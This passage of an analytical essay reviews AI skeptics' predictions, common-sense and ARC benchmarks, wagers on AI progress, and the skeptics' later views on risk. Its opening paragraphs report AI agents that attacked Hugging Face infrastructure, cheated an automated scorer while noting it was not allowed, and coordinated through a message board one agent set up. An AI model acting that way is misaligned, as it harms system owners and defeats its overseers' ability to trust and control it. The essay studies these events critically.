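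It also matters whether fixes carry over to new situations. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is broken or impossible. The engineering account will look much stronger if those models also stop cheating in situations outside their training. If they only avoid the kinds of cheating that OpenAI tested for, they will resemble Jia and Liang's retrained reading system, which had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph.

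OpenAI's most reassuring figure comes from experiments after the incident, in which the models were up to 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. This supports LeCun's point about brakes, but the figure is hard to interpret because it doesn't show whether the models' goals had changed. A small rate can also still matter when there are many agents. If 1% of 50,000 agents would join an attack, a hundredfold reduction leaves five, and a single agent started the message board that the others used.

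The agents' reasoning counts against one version of the skeptics' account. BERT did not represent its task as judging arguments, whereas many of these agents wrote that what they were doing was not allowed. But they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and they rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. The safety researchers would have much stronger evidence if models kept deceiving their developers after repeated attempts to train them not to.

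The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wanted outside investigators to be able to answer after an incident like this, including whether the behaviour can be traced to particular training runs, whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's own investigators spent six days at OpenAI that summer, but their agreement with the company covered none of these questions.

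## How did the skeptics' own tests fare against large language models?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were LLMs, which barely existed when Marcus, Davis and Chollet set out what deep learning couldn't do. The three also proposed tests, and people have since tried LLMs on most of them. The models now do well on nearly all of those, and often got there within a few years of someone calling the test out of reach. Some of these results are suspect, though, for the same reason the high scores of the 2010s were.

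### The trophy and the suitcase

The Winograd Schema Challenge was the most carefully designed of these tests. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010, and Davis wrote most of the questions. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and the same sentence ending in "small". "It" means the trophy when the last word is "large" and the suitcase when it is "small". The computer gets one of the two sentences at random and must work out what the pronoun refers to.

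People work out what the pronoun refers to without noticing, apparently because they know how things fit inside other things. Levesque used pairs of sentences with different answers so that a machine would need the same knowledge. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is right exactly half the time. Niven and Kao later balanced their argument test in much the same way.

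Davis thought one could have "fair confidence" that each Winograd schema would be hard for a machine. He said he couldn't be very confident of this for any particular question in another set, which he proposed in *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People* (2015).

In the only competition, held in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on 60 similar pronoun questions. Two years later, systems built on BERT scored no higher on a version of the test than they would have by always giving the most common answer. In May 2019 a system reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 questions, and in November RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, reached 90.1% after researchers had trained it further on tens of thousands of similar sentences. The panellist who told Yudkowsky that nobody would reach 80 or 90% within two years seems to have been right, but only by a year or so. By 2022 Davis, in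 *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, was confident that GPT-3 would do well on Winograd schemas.

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), including Marcus, discuss what the high scores mean. As a graduate student, Kocijan had built the system that scored 72.5%. The paper found that some of the questions were flawed. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People often write about repairing roofs, so word association gives the answer. Pairing the sentences doesn't prevent this, because the cue is the word that changes between them.

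Other researchers counted 37 such questions among the 273, but these can't explain much of the score. A system that solved all 37 by association and guessed the other 236 would get about 155 right, or 57%. Kocijan and colleagues also quote Elazar and others, who attributed high scores more broadly to lax grading, other cues left in the questions, and knowledge the models had picked up from their enormous training texts. When Elazar's group corrected for these, the models they tested scored significantly lower.

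Kocijan and colleagues argue that the defeat doesn't prove a machine can reason with common sense. A model trained on pronoun questions may use what it has learned about containers only to answer such questions, while a person also uses that knowledge to pack a suitcase or follow a film in which somebody else packs one. The questions also left out most of everyday life, including nearly everything about what one person thinks another believes. They add that solving the trophy sentence isn't necessarily progress towards common-sense reasoning, though they allow that such models would probably also solve schemas on new subjects.

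Davis and his co-authors admit that they had expected much more to follow from success on the test. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to resolve a pronoun because people do, and they now call that a mistake. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis by email in February 2011, long before any system passed, that clever engineers would solve the sentences without solving the problem of understanding, so the objection was not invented to explain away the result. Even so, Davis had expected systems that lacked common sense to find these questions hard. When a system passed, he should have become somewhat less sure either that it lacked common sense or that the questions required it. He and his co-authors revised only the second belief.

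### Folding a watermelon

Besides the polyester salad question, Marcus asked in his 2018 paper whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. He and Davis had used both in 2015 as examples of questions people can answer without being taught. Marcus took them as a sign that general AI would need "entirely different sorts of tools" alongside deep learning.

He had no scores to report, but current LLMs routinely answer questions of this kind. The two original questions are now almost useless as tests because they have been online for more than a decade, often alongside explanations of the answers. A model that answers them correctly might be using what it learned about carrots, or repeating an answer it saw in text about Marcus.

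Davis based his science questions on a more specific theory. He thought that nobody bothers to write down what is obvious, so a program that learned from text would never find it. One of his questions was whether you can fold a watermelon. Because a program might learn to answer "impossible" to every strange question, he added others about things that are possible but pointless, such as putting a tomato on top of a watermelon. Other questions require combining facts, such as whether George can drink his milk after pouring a little bleach into it, as long as he's careful not to swallow any bleach.

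Davis wrote in 2015 that he would not be very surprised if programs could handle his questions about time within ten years, which was a good forecast. A system that solved the whole collection would have surprised him more, since he told AI Impacts in 2019 that this would impress him.

He and Marcus later tested GPT-3 on questions similar to two of these. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) had the model continue a story in which you absentmindedly add bleach to your cranberry juice and are very thirsty. At one setting, you ended up in hospital, which they counted as a success. At another, you took a big gulp and it tasted fine. Another prompt described a child whose mother was in Barcelona and whose father was in Tokyo at the time of the birth. GPT-3's output placed the birth in Barcelona at one setting and in Tokyo at the other. When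 they repeated the question in 2022, the output of a newer version placed the birth on an airplane.

So in 2022 a leading model was still unreliable on something Davis expected any ten-year-old to know. But these were only two variants, not the full collection, and GPT-3 is now several generations old.

Davis's collection also had a high-school level, which combined textbook physics and chemistry with everyday observation. In *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, Davis and Aaronson (2023) tested GPT-4 on 105 original science and maths problems, with access to outside programs for calculation. The programs helped significantly, but GPT-4 often had trouble putting a problem into a form they could use. Davis alone repeated the test with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. In July 2025 he tested newer versions of ChatGPT on 20 problems from high-school and introductory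 university maths. He had started with facts too obvious to teach, and the change of subject may mean that he no longer expected those to cause the models much trouble.

### Frogs on a log

Some of the best-known tests began as demonstrations. In January 2020, Marcus published in The Gradient GPT-2's answers to some very simple prompts. When a prompt described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, the model gave the total as five. It gave English as the fluent language of someone who grew up in Hamburg. On a pilot benchmark Marcus had presented the month before, its accuracy was about 20.6%. He concluded that even massive datasets and enormous computing power had produced superficial and unreliable knowledge, and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

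GPT-3 came out a few months later. Marcus and Davis gave it new problems and published the worst answers in MIT Technology Review, under the title *GPT-3, Bloviator*. In one problem, you add a teaspoon of grape juice to your cranberry juice and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to saw off the top half of the door.

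Marcus and Davis also released the full set of 157 tests, counting 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They called these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had written the tests to be difficult, tried them on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and thrown out those the game handled well. They asked other researchers not to use the set to measure progress.

In *My Bet*, Scott Alexander (2022) gave the latest version of GPT-3 nine prompts that Marcus had used to test GPT-2. He judged that it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers were graded. He then tried six of the prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and scored the new version at 4.5 out of 6. He argued that the next model usually solved each of Marcus's examples within a year or two.

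Alexander also blamed some of the failures on the prompts. Marcus had begun a sentence with "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", and GPT-3 completed it with "Spanish". A language model continues text, and people in New Jersey seldom mention that they speak fluent English. When Alexander instead had the model complete a statement about the first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, it answered "English". A test can therefore understate what a system knows, as well as overstate it when the system passes by using a shortcut.

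Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, replied by running 80 examples, nearly the whole set, on the same newer version. By their count it succeeded on 40 (50%, compared with 45% in 2020), failed on 32 and gave flawed answers on 8. They agreed that the answers had become less bizarre, but the new version got a sum wrong that the old one had got right. In that example, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, and GPT-3 now gave the total as five instead of seven.

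They objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could find improvement but not decline. This is a serious problem because random variation alone can look like improvement. If a model passes each prompt half the time at random, it will fail about six of twelve prompts, then pass about three of those six on a retest, although nothing has changed. The model in Alexander's retest did better, scoring 4.5 out of 6, but six prompts are too few to show much.

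The five-point rise that Davis and Marcus found isn't strong evidence of stagnation either. Treating the tests as independent, which is generous because many were near copies, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times 0.55}{157}+\frac{0.50\times 0.50}{80}}\approx 0.07.$$

The true change could therefore have been anything from a fall of about nine points to a rise of about eighteen. They had also made failure more likely by discarding questions that a related system could answer.

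The improvement became harder to dispute with GPT-4. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023), a LessWrong forum post, reports that GPT-4 solved 15 of Marcus's problems that had exposed failures in GPT-3. If the model had still been right only half the time, and nobody had picked these problems because it passed them, the chance of solving all 15 would have been $0.5^{15}$, or about one in 33,000.

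Luck therefore isn't a plausible explanation, but GPT-4 may have memorised the answers. A reader of the post suspected that OpenAI had included Marcus's famous questions in the training data, and cited Marcus's advice never to test GPT with well-known examples word for word. Another commenter reworded a couple of the questions and found that GPT-4 did just as well. This is mild evidence against memorisation, and rewording all fifteen would have taken little effort.

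Marcus had already granted, in a passage that *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* quotes, that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly. But he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. He offered to bet that he and Davis would quickly find failures in GPT-4, and Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed.

Alexander conceded that his retests didn't prove Marcus wrong about true intelligence, because somebody could keep correcting an old chatbot's mistakes one at a time without making it intelligent. He objected to using such failures as evidence that bigger models would fail too. *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, a contribution to a debate on Steven Pinker's website, defends the tests as probes of whether human language works the way GPT-3 does. On that reading, the tests were never predictions, so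 a later model's success doesn't refute them. But Marcus had also used GPT-2's mistakes to argue about where the field should invest, and that argument does require a prediction.

### Bets with dates

Alexander's wager was about AI-generated images. In 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 often muddled requests that named several objects, giving one object a property that belonged to another. Alexander thought a slightly better model would fix most of this. A reader named Vitor replied that DALL-E 2 failed because it lacked an internal model of the world, and that solving this problem might be as hard as building general AI.

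They agreed on five prompts, including a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth, and a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, an image model got every detail right for at least three of the five prompts, with ten attempts at each. He claimed victory within months using pictures from Google's Imagen, but withdrew the claim after readers objected to them. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), he announced that OpenAI's GPT-4o had won him the bet.

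This refutes Vitor's prediction fairly clearly, though the terms were lenient. A model could fail nine times out of ten on three prompts, fail every time on the other two, and still meet them. Davis kept looking for harder requests. His list of *Reports on Informal Experiments* includes a December 2024 piece with Marcus on image generators' "persistent trouble" with parts, and a July 2025 rerun of tests on unusual body parts.

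Marcus's own main bets are still open. In May 2022 he offered Elon Musk $100,000 that general AI would not arrive by 2029, and other people's pledges soon raised the stake to $500,000. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, calls Davis his "partner in crime" in that offer. They proposed five tasks:

- Watch a film and accurately explain what is going on.
- Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it.
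- Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
- Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-English description.
- Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would have won if AI managed three of them, but he never accepted.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, did accept a bet, in December 2024. It covers ten tasks and runs to the end of 2027. If AI can do at least eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. The list repeats several of the Musk tasks and adds Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human help. Marcus would win if AI failed at those three and did the other seven.

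The tasks on these lists are much harder than the questions about carrots. Hardly any human could win a Nobel Prize, and a competent programmer can seldom promise 10,000 lines of code without a bug. In his post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, Benjamin Todd complains about this kind of pattern, in which new failures replace the ones that models have overcome. Still, a bet with a date and a list of tasks lets other people judge the result, unlike the earlier demonstrations.

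### Chollet's coloured grids

Chollet went further than the others in trying to build a test with no shortcuts. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill by training a system on enough data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system picks up new skills, given what it already knows, and released a set of puzzles for this purpose, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

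Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. In a simple case, the left-hand grid of every pair contains green outlines, some closed and some with a gap. The right-hand grid is the same except that the inside of each closed outline is yellow. You then get a new left-hand grid and have to produce the matching right-hand grid exactly. Most people soon see that they should fill in the closed shapes.

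To solve the puzzle, you need to know what an object is and what "inside" means, but nothing about language or the world. Chollet restricted the puzzles to basic knowledge such as counting, simple geometry and the persistence of objects, and he kept some of them secret for testing. Because each ARC puzzle has its own rule, a cue in one is much less likely to help with the next than it was in the argument test, where BERT could exploit the word "not" because it tended to go with the right answer throughout.

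The test stayed hard for machines for several years. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles, mostly by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o, a far larger and better trained model, scored only about 5% in 2024. On simpler puzzles in the same style, GPT-4 solved barely a third in one category and as few as 3% in another.

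In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC, and 87.5% when it could use far more computation. OpenAI had trained o3 by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The training also included many of ARC's public training puzzles, so o3 had been trained on the format but not on the hidden puzzles. By the summer of 2026 the test no longer separated the best models. The ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the model scored 97.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had already scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle.

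A model may score well on Chollet-style puzzles without finding the intended rules. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Mitchell and her colleagues asked models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. Given the puzzles as text, some models matched people's accuracy, but their stated rules relied more often than people's on surface features that happened to work. The study tested only 2025 models, and a model's stated rule may not be the one it used. The result is still a good reason not to treat a correct grid as proof of a human-like concept.

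The foundation had released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, keeping the same format but using puzzles that combine several rules or depend on context. The version of o3 that OpenAI released the following month scored at most 3%. In February 2026, Google reported a score of 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, consists of small interactive games. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to experiment to work out how a game behaves and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The score also depends on how their number of moves compares with a person's. People can solve all the games. The best AI score at launch was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to the revised version of the foundation's paper. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

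On 3 September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The harness passes the state of the game to the model, carries out the model's moves, and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still see. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the record of a long game may not fit. If something it discovered fifty moves ago is no longer visible, the model may have to rediscover it.

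Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's context-management features, using the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use such features from its developer. These features generally help a model keep or condense the important parts of a long record. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the benchmark, while the foundation says it isn't claiming Astra is general AI.

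The 62.7% score is the one to compare with Opus 5's 30.16%, since the harness should not account for the difference. The 99.9% score suggests that people can now build a system around an LLM that learns these games. Presenting 62.7% and 99.9% as an improvement over time would be misleading, as would crediting the network alone with the higher score. Chollet predicted in 2017 that future systems would combine networks with more ordinary programming, and a harness that manages a model's memory is at least a modest example.

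The table sets out the tests that have scores or results to compare.

| Test | What it was meant to show | Early result | Later result | Was the pass suspect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | Common sense in reading | 58% on similar questions (2016) | 90.1%, RoBERTa (November 2019) | Yes: word associations, leaks from training text |
| Pin-and-carrot questions | Everyday knowledge beyond deep learning | No known attempt (2018) | No formal score; current LLMs answer such questions | Yes: the originals are widely published |
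| Davis's science questions | Facts too obvious to write down | No known program could do them (2015) | Mixed on two variants, GPT-3 (June 2022) | Not a full test |
| Marcus's GPT-2 prompts | Failure to follow simple events | 0 of 9 selected prompts, GPT-2 (2020) | 5 to 7 of 9, GPT-3 (2022) | Small sample made up of earlier failures |
| Marcus and Davis's GPT-3 prompts | No grasp of the world | 45% of 157 tests, GPT-3 (2020) | 50% of 80, newer GPT-3 (2022); 15 of 15 selected problems, GPT-4 (2023) | Yes: possible memorisation |
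| ARC-AGI-1 | Learning new rules from few examples | 0%, GPT-3 (2020) | 98%, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Partly: some models' stated rules used surface features |
| ARC-AGI-2 | The same, with harder rules | 3% at most, o3 (April 2025) | 77.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | The same doubt may apply |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning games without instructions | 0.50%, Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | The higher score depends on OpenAI's features |

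### Changed problems and faulty tests

Jia and Liang exposed shortcuts by adding a sentence to a paragraph, and researchers still find weaknesses in a similar way. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) took 279 of the hardest problems from a well-known collection of competition maths and altered each in two ways. One alteration changed details without affecting the original method of solution, while the other looked just as small but made that method fail.

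OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the problems that needed a new method than on the originals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored about 13 points lower. Some of the drop is probably because the new problems were harder in themselves. But the researchers also found models applying the familiar method without checking whether it still worked.

A loss of 13 or 16 points is much smaller than BERT's fall to chance level. These models had learned a good deal of mathematics but sometimes misapplied it. They are old by 2026 standards, and the loss could be quite different for current models.

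The benchmarks themselves are the other persistent weakness. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software faults. A model reads a written description of each fault, changes the program, and passes if the new code satisfies a set of automatic tests. By late 2025 the best models were passing about 80%. Taken at face value, these scores refute Chollet's 2017 claim that a deep-learning model could not turn a plain-English description into a working program, however much data it had.

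In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and stopped recommending it. OpenAI found signs that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which would raise their scores. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The Decoder describes the findings in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

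Faulty tests lower a model's score, and contamination raises it. About 82 of the 138 problems had bad tests, which is 16% of the full 500. If those tests rejected every correct solution, an honest and perfectly competent programmer might score only about 84%. A model that scored higher might be better at guessing what the tests required, or might remember it. The score is therefore an imprecise measure of programming ability, and small differences near the top mean almost nothing. These faults don't show that the models can't program, though. Chollet claimed that the task was out of reach altogether, but contamination of some problems is a poor explanation for success on hundreds.

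### Shortcuts, scaling and reliability

The skeptics' claim that the networks of the 2010s relied on shortcuts has held up. BERT's accuracy fell to about chance when Niven and Kao balanced the cues in its test, and the results of later models don't change that. If anything, the history of the Winograd schemas strengthens the claim, since cues survived in questions that experts had written to exclude them.

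Their claim that scaling would not help has done much worse. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 were broadly the same kind of network at increasing sizes, and each solved more of the problems that had seemed to require common sense. Gwern had predicted something like this. Marcus had judged from GPT-2 that empiricism, the idea that a system can learn nearly everything from data, had been given "every advantage in the world" and had failed. But GPT-2 was trained with only a small part of the data and computing power that developers would soon use.

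The skeptics' best reply is ARC. Over four years, larger language models raised the score from 0% to about 5%, and the big jump came when OpenAI trained a model, o3, to reason at length. Whether that counts against scaling depends on what one calls a new kind of method. Reinforcement learning was decades old and o3 was still a deep network, so it was not the change of direction that Davis thought the field needed, but it was more than a bigger GPT-4o. Skeptics who said only that larger networks and more text would not be enough can fairly claim some support from this result, but those who said that deep learning could never do such things cannot.

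The third claim, that reliability would lag behind average performance, has aged best. An average score hides the difference. Suppose two models each score 90% on a set of tasks. One always solves the same nine tasks in ten, while the other solves every task nine times in ten. Over ten attempts at a single task, the second model gets through without a mistake with probability

$$0.9^{10}\approx 35\%,$$

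while the first will be perfect on nine tasks and useless on the tenth. A user who knew which tasks to avoid could depend on the first model but not on the second.

GPT-3's answers about the frogs and the child born in Barcelona or Tokyo show the second kind of unreliability, since the result changed with the version or the setting. The altered maths problems show something closer to the first, because the errors were concentrated where the usual method failed. Neither kind shows up in a single score. Most of the tasks in Marcus's bet with Musk require reliability, which is why he asked for code without bugs and for answers a reader could rely on.

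## What did the skeptics conclude about risk once language models arrived?

In March 2023 Marcus signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful models for six months. For years he had said that such systems understood very little, so many of his readers were surprised that he now seemed to be calling them dangerous. He replied that he believed they understood very little and were also dangerous.

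Language models made all the skeptics reconsider whether the systems understood anything, when general AI would come, and how large the risk was. They had often answered these questions together, but after 2020 they began to answer them separately, and people who had agreed in 2019 changed their answers to different questions.

### The wall

Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in 2022, more than eight months before ChatGPT was released, opens with Hinton's 2016 statement that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus wrote that by 2022 deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist.

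Most of the essay is about scaling. Marcus did not accept that the steady fall in language models' loss showed that their comprehension was growing, because loss measures only how well they predict words. He added that the trend was an observation, not a law of nature, and might stop. DeepMind's work on models larger than GPT-3 suggested to him that scaling was already faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

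Marcus also described a 2021 competition to play NetHack, an old computer game that generates a new dungeon every time. A program that relied entirely on hand-written symbolic rules beat the best deep-learning entry by a score of three to one. Marcus suspected that it won because the changing dungeons can't be memorised. As in 2018, he wanted hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods, and he pointed out that AlphaGo already combined a neural network with a search method from the 1950s.

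His doubts about language models' common sense have held up poorly, because GPT-4 handled everyday questions much better a year later. His case for hybrids has held up better. The essay says little about danger except that deep learning is a poor choice where one error can kill someone, as in driving or radiology.

### Why a doubter signed the pause letter

The day before the pause letter was due to appear, Marcus wrote in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that his beliefs had "not in fact changed." He still thought language models had little to do with general AI, and he did not expect machines to start rapidly improving themselves any time soon. He was worried about what he called mediocre AI, unreliable systems that huge numbers of people use and connect to everything else.

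As in 2014, he argued that power matters more than intelligence, and he now added that power depends mostly on access. A single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. Language models had done little harm as a laboratory curiosity, but by March 2023 the company Adept had raised $350 million to let them operate almost any software. OpenAI had also reported that a model could trick a person into solving a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out.

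A rough formula shows why better software doesn't necessarily help. Let $N$ be the number of times people use a system, $f$ the fraction of uses in which it fails, and $h$ the average harm from a failure. The expected harm is then

$$H=N\times f\times h.$$

If a new model fails half as often but people use it ten times as much, $H$ rises fivefold. It rises further if they also give the model more important work, which increases $h$. On this reasoning, regulation makes sense because the technology is poor, much as governments test drugs partly because many of them don't work as claimed.

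Marcus thought the harm might not stay small. He wrote that terrorists with language models might start a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than covid-19, and that many people could die. He said nobody had any idea how likely this was, and that the 1% figure he had mentioned on Twitter was only a thought experiment. He called language models a dress rehearsal for later, more capable machines, and agreed with Hinton that people should already be asking how to control those machines.

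On 16 May 2023 Marcus testified to the US Senate beside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He asked for a national or international agency to govern AI, and for safety reviews, like those for new medicines, before companies release a system widely. Two weeks later Altman and many others signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but Marcus did not. *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (Jammot, 2023) quotes him as saying he wasn't "that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios were not very concrete. He gave a more indirect example, in which somebody uses AI to manipulate the markets, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the quarrel escalates into nuclear war.

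So his claim that his beliefs had not changed is mostly right, although in 2019 he had complained that people gave too much attention to robots taking over the world, and in 2023 he wanted them to worry about other risks as well. He shifted because of evidence about how the machines were deployed, and nothing had persuaded him that they were cleverer than he had thought.

### Sixteen hours, half the time

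Over the next three years Marcus kept saying that language models were a dead end. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that pure scaling had failed to produce general AI despite about half a trillion dollars of investment. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reported that in December he told an audience "you can't really align" language models, meaning that nobody can make them reliably do what people want.

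Marcus's most detailed reply to people alarmed by fast progress was *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, in May 2026. METR had published a new version of its "time horizon" graph, which shows the length of software task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos was at least sixteen hours. Marcus objected that 50% is a low bar and that the graph covers only software. He also thought much of the recent improvement came from symbolic tools around the models, such as programs that run and check code, and he took this as support for hybrids.

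The objection about reliability is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If it completes sixteen-hour tasks half the time, the longest task it completes with probability $p$ takes

$$T_p=16\times\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\ \text{hours}.$$

That comes to about five hours at 80% reliability, 71 minutes at 95%, and 14 minutes at 99%. An employer who can't check the work therefore has a much weaker tool than the headline figure implies. But in this simple model all the figures double together, so 99% reliability on sixteen-hour tasks is only about six doublings away. Marcus himself says that METR's 80% graph has the same general shape as the 50% one. His point about reliability is therefore mainly evidence of what the models can do now, and much less of how fast they are improving.

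He argues separately that they will slow down, because few exponential trends last. A baby that doubles its weight in four months won't keep doubling it until college. He lists shortages of chips and energy, and the difficulty of checking answers outside maths and code, as possible limits. These guesses are reasonable, but he doesn't say when the limits would take effect. He seems to recognize this, since he ends by saying there is no need "(yet?)" to panic.

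### Extinction by 2030

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, told the television host Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that people could stop worrying about that scenario. He accepted Coxon's account of the mood inside the companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Marcus took that estimate as evidence of what the staff think, but said their technical skill gave them no special knowledge of how the wider world works.

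He argues that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how that would lead to the death of every human being. This argument does not depend on networks being shallow. He had reviewed Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and found its explanation of this weak. He grants that superintelligence will "presumably" come eventually.

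This is a fair demand to make of anyone who predicts extinction. It gives less reason to think that catastrophe in general is unlikely, since a disaster can wreck a civilisation and leave survivors, as Marcus himself said in 2023. In *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, Shapira describes an earlier debate between the two men as a dispute over whether the probability of doom is about 50% or under 1%. People who argue about that number can easily mean different events by "doom".

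Marcus also blames those he calls doomers for the companies' wealth. He writes that investors put in billions more every time doomers say AI will kill us all. He offers no evidence that the warnings caused the investment, and rising revenue would have attracted investors too.

Otherwise he sounded more alarmed that autumn than in his reply to Coxon. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports Marcus's warning that AI will cost lives and that self-regulation by companies is not enough. In October, Marcus (2026), in *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?*, described the year's "rogue AI" incidents as "really just bad software", and possibly criminal. Marcus (2026), in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, then listed fraud, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacking, and thought it was easy to argue that generative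 AI had so far been bad for society on the whole. By November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, he had turned to money, and thought unreliable models had not earned enough to justify the trillions being spent.

If nobody can align language models, and one of their descendants becomes the superintelligence he eventually expects, his own premises become frightening. His position therefore depends heavily on his view that general AI will come from some other kind of system. But he has always asked for better hybrids, and by his own account companies are now building them around language models.

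### Mitchell and the two kinds of understanding

Mitchell moved in a different direction. She became less sure that language models lack understanding, and no more worried that they will destroy us.

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Melanie Mitchell wrote a column for *Quanta Magazine*, "What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?" It discusses Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should work out what people want by watching what people do. Mitchell repeated her objection that intelligence may not be separable from goals and values, and concluded that researchers can't properly define the alignment problem without a scientific theory of intelligence.

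ChatGPT was already hard to reconcile with this argument. OpenAI had made it more helpful and less offensive by training it on people's ratings of its answers, without any theory of intelligence. The method is crude, and the blackmail experiments of 2025 showed how far it falls short. But its results suggest that engineers can make some progress on a problem that nobody has defined well.

She and David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, published "The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023. They cite a 2022 survey that asked language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of the 480 respondents, 51% said yes and 49% said no.

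Mitchell and Krakauer leave open whether language models understand. They recall how BERT had used the word "not" to pass a test of argument, and say that human understanding depends on concepts and on models of cause and effect that let people learn from very little. But they also ask whether an enormous set of statistical correlations could serve the same purpose, or even make possible kinds of reasoning that people can't manage. They suggest that there may be more than one kind of understanding, suited to different problems. Mitchell's position had changed since 2018, when she said that machines didn't grasp meaning, and the fluency of the new models seems to be the reason.

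### A vote in Toronto

On 22 June 2023, Mitchell and LeCun debated Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, in Toronto. Mitchell and LeCun opposed the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat", according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*.

Mitchell argued that the threat was speculative and that talk of it distracted from harms already happening, such as disinformation. She also repeated her argument that a machine able to outwit humanity would understand what people meant, and called the opposite assumption the fallacy of dumb superintelligence.

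Readers of the forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* gave the usual reply that such a machine might know what we want and not care. One of them thought she might only have meant that it wouldn't follow a request so literally that it harmed the person who made it. That could be true even if the machine had goals nobody intended. The debaters said little about how likely such goals are.

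Audience support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* therefore records a win for Mitchell and LeCun, who opposed the motion, although most of the audience still disagreed with them.

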